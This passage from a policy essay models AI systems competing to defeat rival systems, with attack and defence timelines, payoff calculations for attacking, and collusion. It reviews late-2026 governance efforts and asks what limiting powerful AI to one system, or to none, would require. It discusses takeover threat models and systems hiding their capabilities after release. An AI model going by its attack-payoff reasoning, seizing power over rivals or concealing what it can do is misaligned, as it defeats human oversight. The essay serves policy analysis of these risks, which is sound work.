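Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. A system that is 15 days behind the first will be safe after 18 days and survive, but one that is 90 days behind will be defeated long before it is ready. If these times are uncertain, the model gives a probability that the first system dominates. With an average lag of 15 days, and a typical variation of 3 days in the lag, 3 days in the attack and 1 day in the defence, that probability is only about 0.3%.

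In this model, it doesn't matter how long systems take to become powerful, because that delays both sides equally. This contradicts Bostrom's example, in which the rival loses because it is still at an early stage. The two differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a finished defence works against an attacker of any strength. If a far more capable system could break any defence, Bostrom's example would be the better guide.

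Defence may also be harder than attack, especially when neither side has invested much. Suppose a laboratory's software has 100 flaws and an attacker finds one at random. If the defender has also found one at random and repaired it, it has a 1% chance of stopping the attack. If it has repaired 99, it has a 99% chance.

A system that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100 points, leaving its rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It does better on average by attacking only if its chance of success is above 50%. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to −100, the chance would have to be above 75%.

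Additional rivals also discourage an attack. If the outcomes are independent, a system with a 90% chance of defeating any one rival has a 59% chance of defeating all five rivals and a 35% chance of defeating all ten. If the rivals run the same software, the attacker could defeat them all by exploiting one flaw.

People could therefore influence how many powerful AI systems there are by strengthening defences or making failed attacks worse for the attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend this because they think several systems would be safer, and they point out that anyone who prefers one system could do the opposite. But few people would want to help an AI system attack successfully. Choosing a single system is also difficult because, as Millidge notes, precautions that stop a dangerous system from seizing power would also stop a trustworthy one from disarming its rivals.

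Both these arguments assume that the systems compete. If they colluded instead, several could act as one without any of them having won.

### The position in December 2026

No developer's public models seem to have a decisive lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) compare models in *The Epoch Brief* using an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. In October, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 169, and Google's best scored 166.

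Models that anyone can download are some months behind the leading public models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level the leading public models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more for attacking rivals. These figures leave out any stronger models that developers have kept private.

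Such a gap matters more the faster models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that downloadable models lag the leading closed models by about 4.4 months, and that the length of the tasks those closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so the leading models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. This is much closer to the 1.4-fold advantage in the example than to the 90-fold one. But task length doesn't measure the ability to defeat a rival, and progress could speed up as AI systems do more of the research.

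Governments have discussed limits on AI but have not agreed on binding ones. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), promising a common framework for evaluating leading models and managing their risks. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

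The United States and China have made smaller commitments to each other. They agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American treasury secretary said the two presidents agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

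None of these agreements limits how many powerful systems anyone may build. Optimists can reply that diplomacy takes time, but there may not be much time. The path to the Montreal Protocol took 14 years, about 55 times as long as a developer that is 93 days behind might need to reach the leader's current level.

### What would a limit of one require?

A realistic single-system policy would allow one very powerful design under one authority, and everyone else would have to stop short of that level.

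To limit the number of powerful AI systems, inspectors would need to find any other project capable of building one. The leading models require large data centres, which are hard to hide, but better methods could make smaller data centres sufficient. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance each year of finding a secret project. If the project needs three years, they have an 87.5% chance of finding it in time. If better methods cut this to one year, the chance falls to 50%.

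They would also have to check that nobody had stolen a copy from the authorised project. Testing weaker systems once wouldn't be enough. Critch and Krueger warn that a system may become prepotent after release, or behave in ways that hide what it can do.

Somebody would have to enforce a limit of one system against anyone who broke it, including a country with nuclear weapons. Before the single system existed, this would take sanctions, control over the supply of computer chips, or force. Afterwards, the system could find and shut down its rivals. But reliable enforcement might require a system that could shut down rivals built by any government, and people have most reason to fear that kind of system because it would be very hard to stop.

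The leaders would also have to hold back, although they expect to gain the most from racing. Suppose the winner gets 100 points, the leader has a 60% chance of winning, and its only rival has a 40% chance. The race also has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Racing is then worth 48 points to the leader and 32 to its rival. If they could avoid the catastrophe by building one system together, they would have 100 points to share instead of 80.

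No deal is possible if both are overconfident. If the leader thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and its rival thinks it has a 60% chance, racing looks worth 64 points to the leader and 48 to the rival, which add up to more than 100. If both judge their chances correctly but see no danger of catastrophe, they have nothing to gain from a deal.

Donald Trump's position in September resembles both cases. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" and said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He rejected combining the two countries' AI efforts, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

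Some of the people building the leading systems are more willing to hold back. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*. But the accord AI executives signed in September was only "morally binding", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). A company that keeps such a promise may lose business to one that breaks it.

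The transition could be the most dangerous time, because Fearon's commitment problem could lead rivals to attack while they still can. Bostrom warns that it would be risky for one nation to create a singleton by force while its opponents still had significant power. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton can be risky too.

A peaceful transition would also require trust. Each country would have to give up its own most powerful systems, and the first to do so would depend on the others' promises. If every country kept a copy in reserve until it trusted the shared system, there would still be several systems. The countries could instead cut back in small, equal steps, with inspections after each, so that nobody could gain much by cheating at any one step. This might take years, and it would work only if secret projects couldn't overtake the countries that kept their word.

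### What would a limit of none require?

People could instead agree not to build any very powerful AI systems. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on the most advanced AI models, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

A ban would also need inspectors and penalties, but its rules would be simpler. Any very powerful system would break them, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell an authorised system from an unauthorised copy. Thieves would have no finished model to steal, and nobody would have to settle whose instructions a powerful system should follow. Countries would also have less reason to attack one another first, provided they believed the ban was working.

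The main difficulty is making a ban last. A single system might eventually enforce its own monopoly, but people would have to enforce a ban themselves for as long as anyone could build what it forbids. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years and a 37% chance of lasting a century. The annual risk would probably grow as computers became cheaper and training methods improved. But even a ten-year ban would give researchers time to improve oversight, and people could then reconsider the limit.

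Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that whether humanity can avoid ever building power-seeking AI depends partly on how strong the economic and military reasons for building it are. They also point out that having more AI projects makes it less likely that one system will dominate, but harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AI at all. A government that encourages competition to guard against a single dominant system therefore makes a ban less likely.

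A ban needn't cover weaker AI, so people could keep many of its benefits. But weaker systems can become impossible to stop as a group, even if each stays within the ban's limit, as in Critch and Krueger's example of automated companies. This could also happen if people allow one very powerful system and many weaker ones. Under either policy, overseers would still have to understand how the permitted systems affect one another.
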